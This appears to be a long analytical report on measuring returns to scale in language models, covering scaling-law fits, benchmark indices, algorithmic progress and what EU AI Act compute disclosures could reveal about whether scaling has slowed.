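L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can fully predict the next word of a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They describe one team's models, data and tokeniser, and later researchers have revised them.

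The team checked its conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Suppose a developer has ten times the compute. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the developer can multiply both parameters and tokens by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The predicted loss then falls to about 1.86. The table continues the calculation for two more tenfold steps.

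| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

A loss of 1.937 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 6.9 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.865 to about 6.5.

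The falls get smaller because each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining loss above E. Each step also takes ten times as much extra compute as the one before, so a given reduction in loss takes about 14 times as much compute in the second step as in the first. The law therefore predicts a flattening curve, and a wall would show up only as a departure from that curve. For example, if a run with 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP ended at a loss of 1.81, it would have done no better than the law predicts for a tenth of the compute.

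### What later fits changed

The original values were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula with the published values fitted them badly. One cause was rounding β to 0.28 when the fit had given 0.2849, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Another was that the fitting software had stopped too early, which one of the original team's lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explained the implausibly narrow error margins, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

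*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains another fit, to points from the original team's experiments on C4, a collection of web text. Repeating the tenfold step with each set of values gives:

| Fit | E | α | β | Loss before | Loss after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.937 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.974 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
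| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.025 | 1.973 | 0.052 |

An analyst using the 2022 values would expect a fall of 0.072. A measured fall of 0.053, which is what the corrected values predict, would then look like a shortfall of more than a quarter.

The corrected values also resolved a disagreement over how to divide compute between parameters and data. The 2022 formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the same team's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The new fit also gives about 20. Its exponents, α and β, are nearly equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when they are equal, the best ratio is the same for any amount of compute.

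A test has to use parameters and tokens separately, because a developer that departs from this ratio gets less from its compute even though the scaling law still holds. With the corrected values, spending the whole tenfold increase on data lowers the loss by only 0.043, compared with 0.053 when parameters and data grow together. A model with 70 billion parameters can't get below a loss of about 1.90, however much data the developer adds. The dense K2-Horizon model mentioned earlier had more than 600 tokens per parameter, so comparing it with Chinchilla by compute alone would make scaling look worse than it is.

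### Is a departure real?

A model can miss the curve because scaling has weakened or because the curve was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best achievable losses bend slightly as compute grows, so small and large models suggest different trends. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests how well Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts the loss of larger runs from smaller ones. It finds that the formula is "not a great predictive model", with errors that grow as the gap in compute widens.

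Newer formulas may predict better than the 2022 formula. In one set of tests in *Skaling* (2026), the 2022 formula's error on the most distant predictions was about six times that of the proposed replacement, but the difference was small when both were fitted to a fuller set of runs.

The choice of training runs matters as much as the formula. If all the models used for fitting have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the analyst can't tell which input caused the improvement. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that the 2022 formula, when fitted to such models, explained on average 78% of the variation in loss among models with other ratios, while an older formula explained only 50%.

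Fitting the law also takes many models. It has five constants, so a company's last three flagship models could not determine them. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) adds that the fit needs near-optimal losses across a broad set of model and data sizes. Otherwise, the higher loss from a badly chosen learning rate (how strongly training adjusts the parameters at each step) could be mistaken for the effect of a small model. Companies can run dozens of small experiments to fit the law, but outsiders rarely see them. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that even published studies often leave out details needed to repeat them.

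A test can tolerate moderate errors in compute. With the corrected values, a 30% error in compute at 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP shifts the predicted loss by only 0.005 to 0.007, roughly a tenth of the fall expected from a tenfold increase in compute. The loss has to be measured much more carefully, because a test must detect differences in the second and third decimal places.

### Loss on a common text

Loss is the natural outcome measure for a test of a scaling law, because the law predicts loss directly and loss keeps changing even when models are already very good. But a company usually measures loss on its own data. If the company switched to more predictable text, its loss would fall even if its models had not improved. The test therefore has to measure every model's loss on the same text, ideally text that was in none of their training data.

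Tokenisers are another problem, because one that splits text into longer pieces leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) warned in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that some constants in their formulas depended on the tokeniser and had no fundamental meaning.

Analysts can avoid this by dividing a model's total prediction error on a text by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every tokeniser. On computer code from The Pile, a public text collection, Chinchilla scored 0.337 bits per byte (lower is better). Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and about the same training compute, scored 0.377. Hoffmann and colleagues still gave more weight to other tests, because Chinchilla had trained on over four times as much data and might have seen more of the test text.

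Loss also doesn't measure much of what happens after pre-training, when the goal is no longer to predict ordinary text. A fair comparison would need the version of each model from the end of pre-training, which companies often don't release. Erben and colleagues write that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, partly because models now do more computation while answering. Loss alone therefore can't show whether lower loss still brings more useful ability.

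### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, come closer to measuring useful ability, but their scores can't exceed 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a score as an S-shaped function of the model's ability:

score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

S turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose ability grows steadily over four successive models, with each one raising the input to S by 1. Starting from 50%, their scores would be 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the gains would shrink from 23 points to 3 despite the steady growth in ability. Below 50%, steady progress looks like acceleration.

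Most benchmarks saturate within months or years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Mistakes in the questions can lower the highest score a model can achieve. Switching to a harder benchmark breaks the series of comparable scores.

Scores also depend on the prompt, the software that lets a model use tools and the amount of computation allowed per answer. If a company tests its old model with quick answers and its new one with long reasoning, the improvement may have little to do with training compute. A fair test would use the same set-up for both models, or at least report scores at several levels of computation per answer.

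### Combined indices

Ho and colleagues used their formula to put many benchmarks on one scale. This lets them compare two models that have no benchmark in common, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks. They estimated the abilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores. Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the team works, uses the same method with a different scale for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

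On the paper's ability scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The trend bends in spring 2024, after which progress was almost twice as fast. But the researchers' method for detecting accelerations falsely detected one 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. An apparent slowdown would deserve similar caution.

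An index like this reduces the problem of saturation, but it still depends on which benchmarks are included and on the differing conditions under which people ran them. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, so adding more coding tests would raise their position. The newest benchmarks are hard to place because few models have scored well on them yet.

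Returns to scale also follow a different pattern when measured by the index rather than by loss. Across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the index by about 0.39 units on average. If the relationship is a straight line, as the researchers assume, the next tenfold increase adds another 0.39. Loss falls by less with each tenfold increase. Two analysts using different measures could therefore disagree about whether the same models show shrinking gains per tenfold increase, although both would agree that each additional FLOP achieves less than the one before.

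### How counting changed the answer

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers with more compute should use most of the increase to train larger models. They found that the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power of 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. With a hundred times as much compute, a developer would use 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data under the 2020 result, but ten times as much of both under the 2022 result.

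Much of the disagreement came from how parameters were counted. The 2020 study left out the embedding parameters (the vocabulary tables), and many of its models were so small that these tables held a large share of their parameters.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used the Chinchilla law to simulate models as small as those in the 2020 study, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. They got exponents of 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 2020 result. They then trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

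Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result on two datasets and then changed the method step by step.

| Method | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up at the start of training | 0.60 | 0.60 |
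| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning training settings for each model size instead | 0.52 | 0.50 |

In this paper, counting explains a little under half of the gap, and the rest comes from how the researchers trained their small models. Pearce and Song attribute more of the gap to counting, but in both papers the choice of how to count changed advice that developers had followed when using large amounts of compute.

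A counting error changes the fitted exponent when the percentage error varies with model size. If every parameter count were twice the true number, the fit would give a different value for A but the same exponent. Embeddings are now too small a share of the largest models to matter much, but mixture-of-experts designs could cause a similar problem. If larger models use a smaller share of their parameters for each token, a curve based on total parameters would make additional parameters look less useful than they are.

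### Algorithmic progress

Even with perfect counts, models from different years differ in more than size, because developers also find better architectures, training settings and data. Researchers usually express this algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year.

In 2024 a team including Ho and Besiroglu estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for a gain of only about 3,360 times over the same period.

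| Estimate | Published | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Team including Ho and Besiroglu | 2024 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | November 2025, since revised | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | December 2025 | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | December 2025 | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) |

The two lower estimates cover pre-training up to 2023, while the two higher ones are based on the combined index and include recent reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times the pre-training compute would have, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

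The uncertainty is large enough to decide the result of a test. Suppose a company trains one model with 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP and another, two years later, with 25 times as much. Using the corrected law and treating better methods simply as extra compute, the predicted fall in loss is:

- 0.068 if methods did not improve
- 0.089 if they improved 2.1-fold a year
- 0.110 if they improved 6-fold a year

A measured fall of 0.089 would be larger than predicted in the first case, equal to the prediction in the second and a fifth smaller than predicted in the third. An analyst could report that scaling was doing better than expected or had begun to fail, depending only on the assumed rate of progress.

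Comparing models of different sizes that a company trained with the same methods and data avoids much of this problem. Ho and colleagues used four models from each LLaMA generation and left out distilled models, whose recorded compute is incomplete. Even so, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute ranged from about 0.28 units for LLaMA 3.1 to 0.46 for LLaMA 2. The researchers could not explain the low figure for LLaMA 3.1. The variation between generations is the main reason their estimates range so widely.

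It may also be impossible to separate better methods from scale completely. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with the transformer architecture, which nearly all language models now use, and with its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating far beyond their experiments, the researchers attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data.

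If that is right, part of what other studies count as algorithmic progress was a return to scale, because developers needed more compute to benefit fully from the better methods. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. In one calculation by the same team, mixture-of-experts models of growing size improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but their rate of improvement is zero relative to an ordinary transformer because they are always about twice as efficient.

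## Which claims about scaling could these figures test?

If an analyst at the AI Office had a completed Form for every general-purpose model on the EU market, the Forms would be most useful for checking whether training inputs have stopped growing. They would contain only part of the evidence needed to test the other three claims.

| Claim | Could the Forms test it? | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
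| Training inputs have stopped growing | Yes, for released models | Unreleased models, active parameters |
| Loss falls less than the scaling law predicts | No | Loss, and smaller models trained the same way |
| Lower loss no longer brings more useful ability | No, although compute could be compared with benchmark scores | Loss, and task results under equal conditions |
| The gains no longer justify their cost | No, although the final training run could be priced roughly | Research costs, running costs and the value to users |

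### Are training inputs still growing?

The analyst could sort the Forms by release date and see whether the largest compute figure still rises from year to year. The 30% margin would rarely hide the trend. If the largest training runs grew fivefold in a year, the reported figures would still rise at least 2.7-fold, even if the earlier figure were 30% too high and the later one 30% too low.

In 2025, the claim that inputs had almost stopped growing could have been right about the best models and wrong about the largest. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models grew about fivefold a year, which would amount to a 56-fold increase over the same period. The two trends differ because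 some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

The analyst could use the Forms to plot both trends. But the Forms would not include models that companies trained but never released, so a plateau among released models might only mean that companies were withholding their largest ones.

### The case of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until 2025, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with roughly 100 times more compute than the last. GPT-5 broke this pattern, and Epoch AI estimated that it took less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend, and that the reversal seemed to confirm headlines declaring scaling dead.

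The training compute figures on the Form for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could settle whether Epoch AI was right that GPT-5 used less. If the GPT-4.5 figure were more than 1.9 times the GPT-5 figure, errors within the 30% margin could not reverse the order. If the gap were smaller, the analyst would have to read how OpenAI made each estimate.

The official figures would be cumulative, whereas Epoch AI's estimate covers the final training run. If OpenAI had used a large model to write private training text for GPT-5, the official count would include the compute used to generate that text, but not the compute used to train the large model. Epoch AI cites this possibility as a reason training compute is hard to define.

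A confirmed fall in compute would still not mean that larger runs had stopped helping. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Until about September 2024, most language models took around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for later training. New reasoning techniques then made later training far more productive, and Epoch AI illustrates the effect with rough costs:

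- $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of later training with the older methods
- $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of later training with the new ones

Both combinations perform about equally well, although the second costs a ninth as much. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so would have taken too much time, experimentation and suitable data while competitors were catching up.

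OpenAI's total use of compute probably rose during the same period. Using press reports of OpenAI's projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. An analyst with only the two Forms would see the smaller training run but not the growing number of experiments.

Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the Forms for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra could already show whether compute had started growing again, though a comparison with GPT-4.5 may have to wait.

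### Older and withdrawn models

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). The documentation duties had begun five days earlier, so OpenAI needed a record of GPT-5's compute at release. The European Commission also expected companies that had already trained a systemic-risk model for later release to notify it within two weeks of 2 August. If GPT-5 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission should have received an estimate of its training compute by mid-August.

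GPT-4.5 came out earlier in 2025, so it is what Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) calls a "legacy" model. OpenAI has until 2 August 2027 to complete the model's documentation.

Some newer products might share that delay. This is an inference from two passages in the guidelines, and the Commission has not stated it as a rule. One applies the 2027 date to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", and the other treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle. Suppose a company released a model in spring 2025, then added a great deal of reinforcement learning and sold the result under a new name in 2026. It could argue that the new product was still the old model, so its documentation was not due until August 2027.

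OpenAI's descriptions of its recent models do not support this argument. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) says that the model, released in the EU on 11 December 2025, is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the same of that model. Neither statement proves that OpenAI started a new pre-training run, because the corresponding field on the Form concerns only models "previously placed on the market". Two products could therefore share a base model that OpenAI never released.

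Both summaries also cover later releases in the same lifecycle. If GPT-6.2 Astra is such a release, it may share its documentation with GPT-6 Astra. The analyst would then have one current Form for two products with different benchmark scores.

Companies often retire models within a few years, and it is unclear whether they must still document those they retire before August 2027. The transitional clause covers models that "have been placed on the market" before August 2025 and makes no exception for those since withdrawn. Read literally, it would still require OpenAI to document GPT-4.5 after retiring it. But the guidelines describe a model's lifecycle as its development, market availability and use, so a company could argue that the duty to keep documentation ends when nobody can use the model any more. If the Commission accepted this argument, companies might never produce official figures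 for many models from 2023 and 2024.

In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the allowance for justified gaps in older models' records applies to the public training summary, so it would not excuse a missing compute figure.

### Loss and useful ability

To test whether loss still falls as predicted, the analyst could use a scaling law to calculate each model's expected loss from its parameter and token counts, but the Forms contain no measured loss to compare with it. Even if a model's weights are published, the analyst could usually measure the loss of only the final version, after the later training stages.

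Without loss figures, an analyst can't test whether lower loss still improves useful abilities. The closest substitute is to compare training compute with benchmark scores. If scores stopped rising with compute, it could mean that loss had stopped falling or that lower loss no longer helped with the tasks.

Scores on particular tasks can also rise with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data. The fine-tuning took about 2% of the original training compute. They conclude that compute is only weakly correlated with average performance across many tasks and is not a reliable guide to performance on any single task.

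A high average score doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* listed a test of six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest of the six on its capabilities index.

### Are the gains worth the cost?

Hardware days allow a rough estimate of the final training run's cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of $1.50 to $3 per hour for an H100 chip in its work on OpenAI's spending. At that price, the 2 × 10^5 H100 days in the Form's sample entry would cost about $7 million to $14 million.

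The final training run is a small part of a large developer's total compute spending. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. That would be at most a tenth of OpenAI's estimated spending on research and development compute in 2024. The Form has no field for the rest of this spending, for revenue, or for benefits to users. Outside estimates of company spending are more informative. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

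### Comparing compute with benchmark scores

The Forms could contribute most to a study of returns by supplying compute figures to match with public benchmark scores. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) already does this with outside estimates of compute. It analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to examine how much of the difference in performance came from compute and how much from better methods.

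They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), after a correction for guessing. They stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so the fitted line does not flatten just because scores approach the maximum. The period effect measures improvements shared by the whole field, and the developer effect measures how much better or worse a company's models perform than others with the same compute. The slope, b, is the gain from ten times as much compute.

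| Sample | Models | Slope b | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Major developers, half with less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.24 |
| Major developers, half with more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

Ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69% if the slope is 0.79, but only to about 61% if it is 0.47.

The much lower slope among the larger models could reflect shrinking returns or inaccurate compute figures. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Random errors in compute flatten the fitted line, and they are probably largest for these models. The researchers also checked whether the slope had changed over time and found no statistically significant difference.

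GPT-4.5 shows how much one estimate can matter. The researchers compared it with Llama 2 70B, the best-scoring model in the first of their three periods. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. The researchers calculated that compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, and concluded that scaling could account for the entire improvement.

That calculation uses 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, for GPT-4.5. But the blogger tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and Epoch AI suggests a range of about 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP for models similar to GPT-4. Together these imply a far lower figure, between 1 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. With the same slope, compute would explain between 1.7 and 2.1 of the 2.5 points, or about 65% to 85% of the improvement.

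Scaling would still be the largest contributor, but better methods would no longer look unnecessary. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose figures depended on LifeArchitect.ai, they also found that compute was the main source of progress among the best models.

An official compute figure would also avoid a possible error in the researchers' method. They calculated compute from parameters and tokens, and using the total parameters of a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 would overstate its compute 18-fold.

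The AI Office could not simply repeat this study with official figures, because all 809 models came out before August 2025. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much computation these models use to answer. Many of the newer models with Forms are reasoning models, so the analyst would need benchmark results with a known amount of computation per answer.

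### How much would more accurate compute figures help?

Random errors in compute move some models too far to the left on a chart and others too far to the right, while their scores stay the same. The fitted line becomes flatter than it should be. In a simple regression with compute as the only input, the size of the effect is

measured slope ÷ true slope = V ÷ (V + v),

where V is the variance of the true values of log₁₀(compute) and v is the variance of the errors on the same scale.

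Suppose the models are spread evenly on a log scale from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. All of them would be presumed to have systemic risk, so the same cumulative definition of compute would apply. The range covers two powers of ten, so the variance of log10 compute is V = 2² ÷ 12 ≈ 0.333.

If official figures have a standard error of 30%, the error on the log scale is log₁₀(1.3) ≈ 0.114, so v ≈ 0.114² ≈ 0.013. The measured slope would then be 0.333 ÷ 0.346 ≈ 96% of the true slope.

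An outside estimate might be accurate to within a factor of three at 90% confidence. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, their standard deviation is log₁₀(3) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.29, so v ≈ 0.084 and the measured slope is 80% of the true one.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes three bands, the narrowest of which is a factor of three. The table applies the same calculation to each band.

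| Compute figure | Assumed error | Slope understated by |
|---|---|---|
| Official estimate | 30% standard error | 4% |
| Epoch AI, "Confident" | Factor of 3 at 90% confidence | 20% |
| Epoch AI, "Likely" | Factor of 10 at 90% confidence | 53% |
| Epoch AI, "Speculative" | Factor of 31 at 90% confidence | 71% |

Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate speculative. Such labels can understate how certain a compute estimate is, because Epoch AI bases them on the least certain of a model's compute, parameter and data figures. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, about a factor of three in each direction. Outside estimates for large commercial models therefore vary widely in quality, and the 20% figure is closer to a best case than an average.

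Some outside estimates of training compute cannot be used to study how compute relates to benchmark scores. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its benchmark scores, so including that estimate would make the study partly circular. Epoch AI warns users to leave such estimates out of these studies. With official figures, an analyst could include these models.

The 4% for official figures treats the Commission's 30% as a standard error, but the guidelines describe it as an overall margin, which is stricter. If the errors were spread evenly between −30% and +30%, the slope would be only about 2% too low.

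Other assumptions make the calculation too optimistic. It assumes that errors are unrelated to a model's size or score, and it omits the period and developer effects. Including those effects would leave less variation in compute for estimating the slope. If they accounted for half of the variation, the slope would be about 7% too low with official figures and a third too low with a factor-of-three error.

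Errors that grow with model size can distort scaling estimates more than random ones. Suppose generating private synthetic data adds 5% to the official compute count at 10^25 FLOP and 50% at 10^27, rising steadily in between. A slope fitted to the official counts would be about 7% lower than one fitted to the compute used for parameter updates, even if every provider's arithmetic were perfect.

An analyst who knows the size of the random errors can partly correct for them. With a factor-of-three error, dividing the measured slope by 0.8 gives the true slope on average. Official figures would make that correction smaller and more trustworthy.

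### Why the models themselves are a bigger problem

Even perfect compute figures would not fully explain performance, because models trained with the same compute perform very differently. After accounting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from major developers. On a harder mathematics test, the difference was 186-fold.

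If the variation follows a normal distribution, the 41-fold difference corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.63 on the log scale. This standard deviation is more than five times the assumed error in an official compute figure and about twice the error in a good outside estimate. Multiplying it by the slope of 0.79 gives about 0.5 points of log-odds.

Replacing good outside estimates with official figures would therefore reduce the scatter around the fitted line only slightly. It would remove most of the bias and improve the precision of the slope about as much as adding 17% more models would. The benefit would be greater where the outside estimates were poor.

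There may also be too few models for a reliable test. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 6 and 35 models will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with a median of about 15. If 15 models were spread evenly over that factor of ten and varied as much as those above, the 95% margin of error on the slope would be about ±0.9, too wide to distinguish a slope of 0.79 from one of 0.47, or either from zero.

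More models and a wider range of compute would narrow the margin of error. The same paper forecasts that 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. If 165 models were spread evenly over two powers of ten in compute, the margin would fall to about ±0.13, enough to distinguish the two slopes.

That is probably too optimistic, because many models are not independent. In the data collected by Mertens and colleagues, 770 models on a public leaderboard came from 211 base models. Several versions built on the same pre-training run provide less information about scaling than the same number of separate runs. Collecting 165 models would also take years, during which training methods would change.

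The single compute entry also does not separate pre-training from later training, a problem that adding more models would not solve. In Epoch AI's cost example for a reasoning model, pre-training cost $20 million and later training $2 million. Tripling the later training would raise the total from $22 million to $26 million (18%), while tripling the pre-training would raise it to $62 million (180%). Epoch AI thinks the improvement from tripling the later training could be at least as large as that from tripling the pre-training. If the two improvements were equal, an analyst who saw only the totals would find about six times as much gain per tenfold increase in compute from tripling the later training.

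This gap should narrow as later training takes up more of the total. Epoch AI cited an estimate that companies could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months, but did not expect such growth to last much longer than a year. Until the split between the stages settles, a change in the slope could simply reflect a change in how companies divide their compute.

### Comparing models from one developer

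Comparing models of several sizes from one company and one generation reduces these problems. The blogger tmychow used eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released over eight months in 2024. tmychow fitted a relationship between their pre-training compute and benchmark performance, then used it to predict how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4. GPT-4.5 performed about as well as predicted, or slightly better. This suggests that pre-training still brought the expected gains in early 2025, assuming OpenAI's returns were similar to Meta's.

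To find out whether returns have changed, the analyst needs successive generations, and then compute and methods usually improve together. Suppose a company uses five times as much compute every year and its log-odds on a benchmark rise by 0.81 a year. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Slope for compute | Yearly gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.79 | 0.81 |
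| 6-fold | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Both rates of improvement are within the range of published estimates. A longer series would not distinguish between the two explanations if compute kept growing and methods kept improving at the same rates, because both explanations would continue to predict the same scores.

A pair like GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is unusually useful because, if Epoch AI is right, compute fell from one to the other while methods improved, so an analyst could separate their effects more easily. But OpenAI also shifted more effort to the later stages of training, and the Forms would not show how much compute went into each stage.

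Models from the same company also differ for reasons other than compute. If their log-odds vary for those reasons with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between any two models has a standard deviation of about 0.7, while ten times as much compute would be expected to add 0.47 to 0.79. Flagship models may vary less than a company's whole range, which includes specialised models, but comparing a single pair would still give weak evidence.

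Companies also tend to put compute where they expect the best results. If OpenAI had expected a larger pre-training run to bring more improvement than reinforcement learning, it might have made GPT-5 larger. GPT-5's documentation could show how much compute the model took, but not how well it would have performed with ten times as much pre-training.

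## What is already public, and could more be published?

The summary of training content is the only document about training that every provider must publish, including providers of open-source models. They must publish it by the time the model enters the EU market. It has no fields for parameters, compute or energy. Its one measure of scale is the size of the training data, for which the provider only has to tick one of three ranges for each type of data.

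### The size bands

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets these bands:

| Data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
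| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The provider adds up the data from all sources and training stages, after cleaning and filtering. It may leave out datasets that keep changing, and may give an approximate size in another unit.

The upper limit of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the lower limit. Training a dense model with 8 billion parameters on an amount of text within that band could take anywhere from 5 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. According to the corrected version of the 2022 scaling law, limited data would add about 1.06 to the model's loss at the lower limit and only 0.04 at the upper limit.

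The highest band, more than 10 trillion text tokens, has no upper limit, and most large developers are in it. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared 11 entries from July 2026. Developers put six of them in the highest band, five in the middle band and none in the lowest. The six were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Muse Spark and two open models, Apertus-70B and SmolLM3-3B.

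SmolLM3-3B has 3 billion parameters, so training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Any model in the same data-size band that exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP took more than 50 times as much compute. The summaries for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark also report the highest band for images, audio and video, so they do not show which of the four models was trained on the most data.

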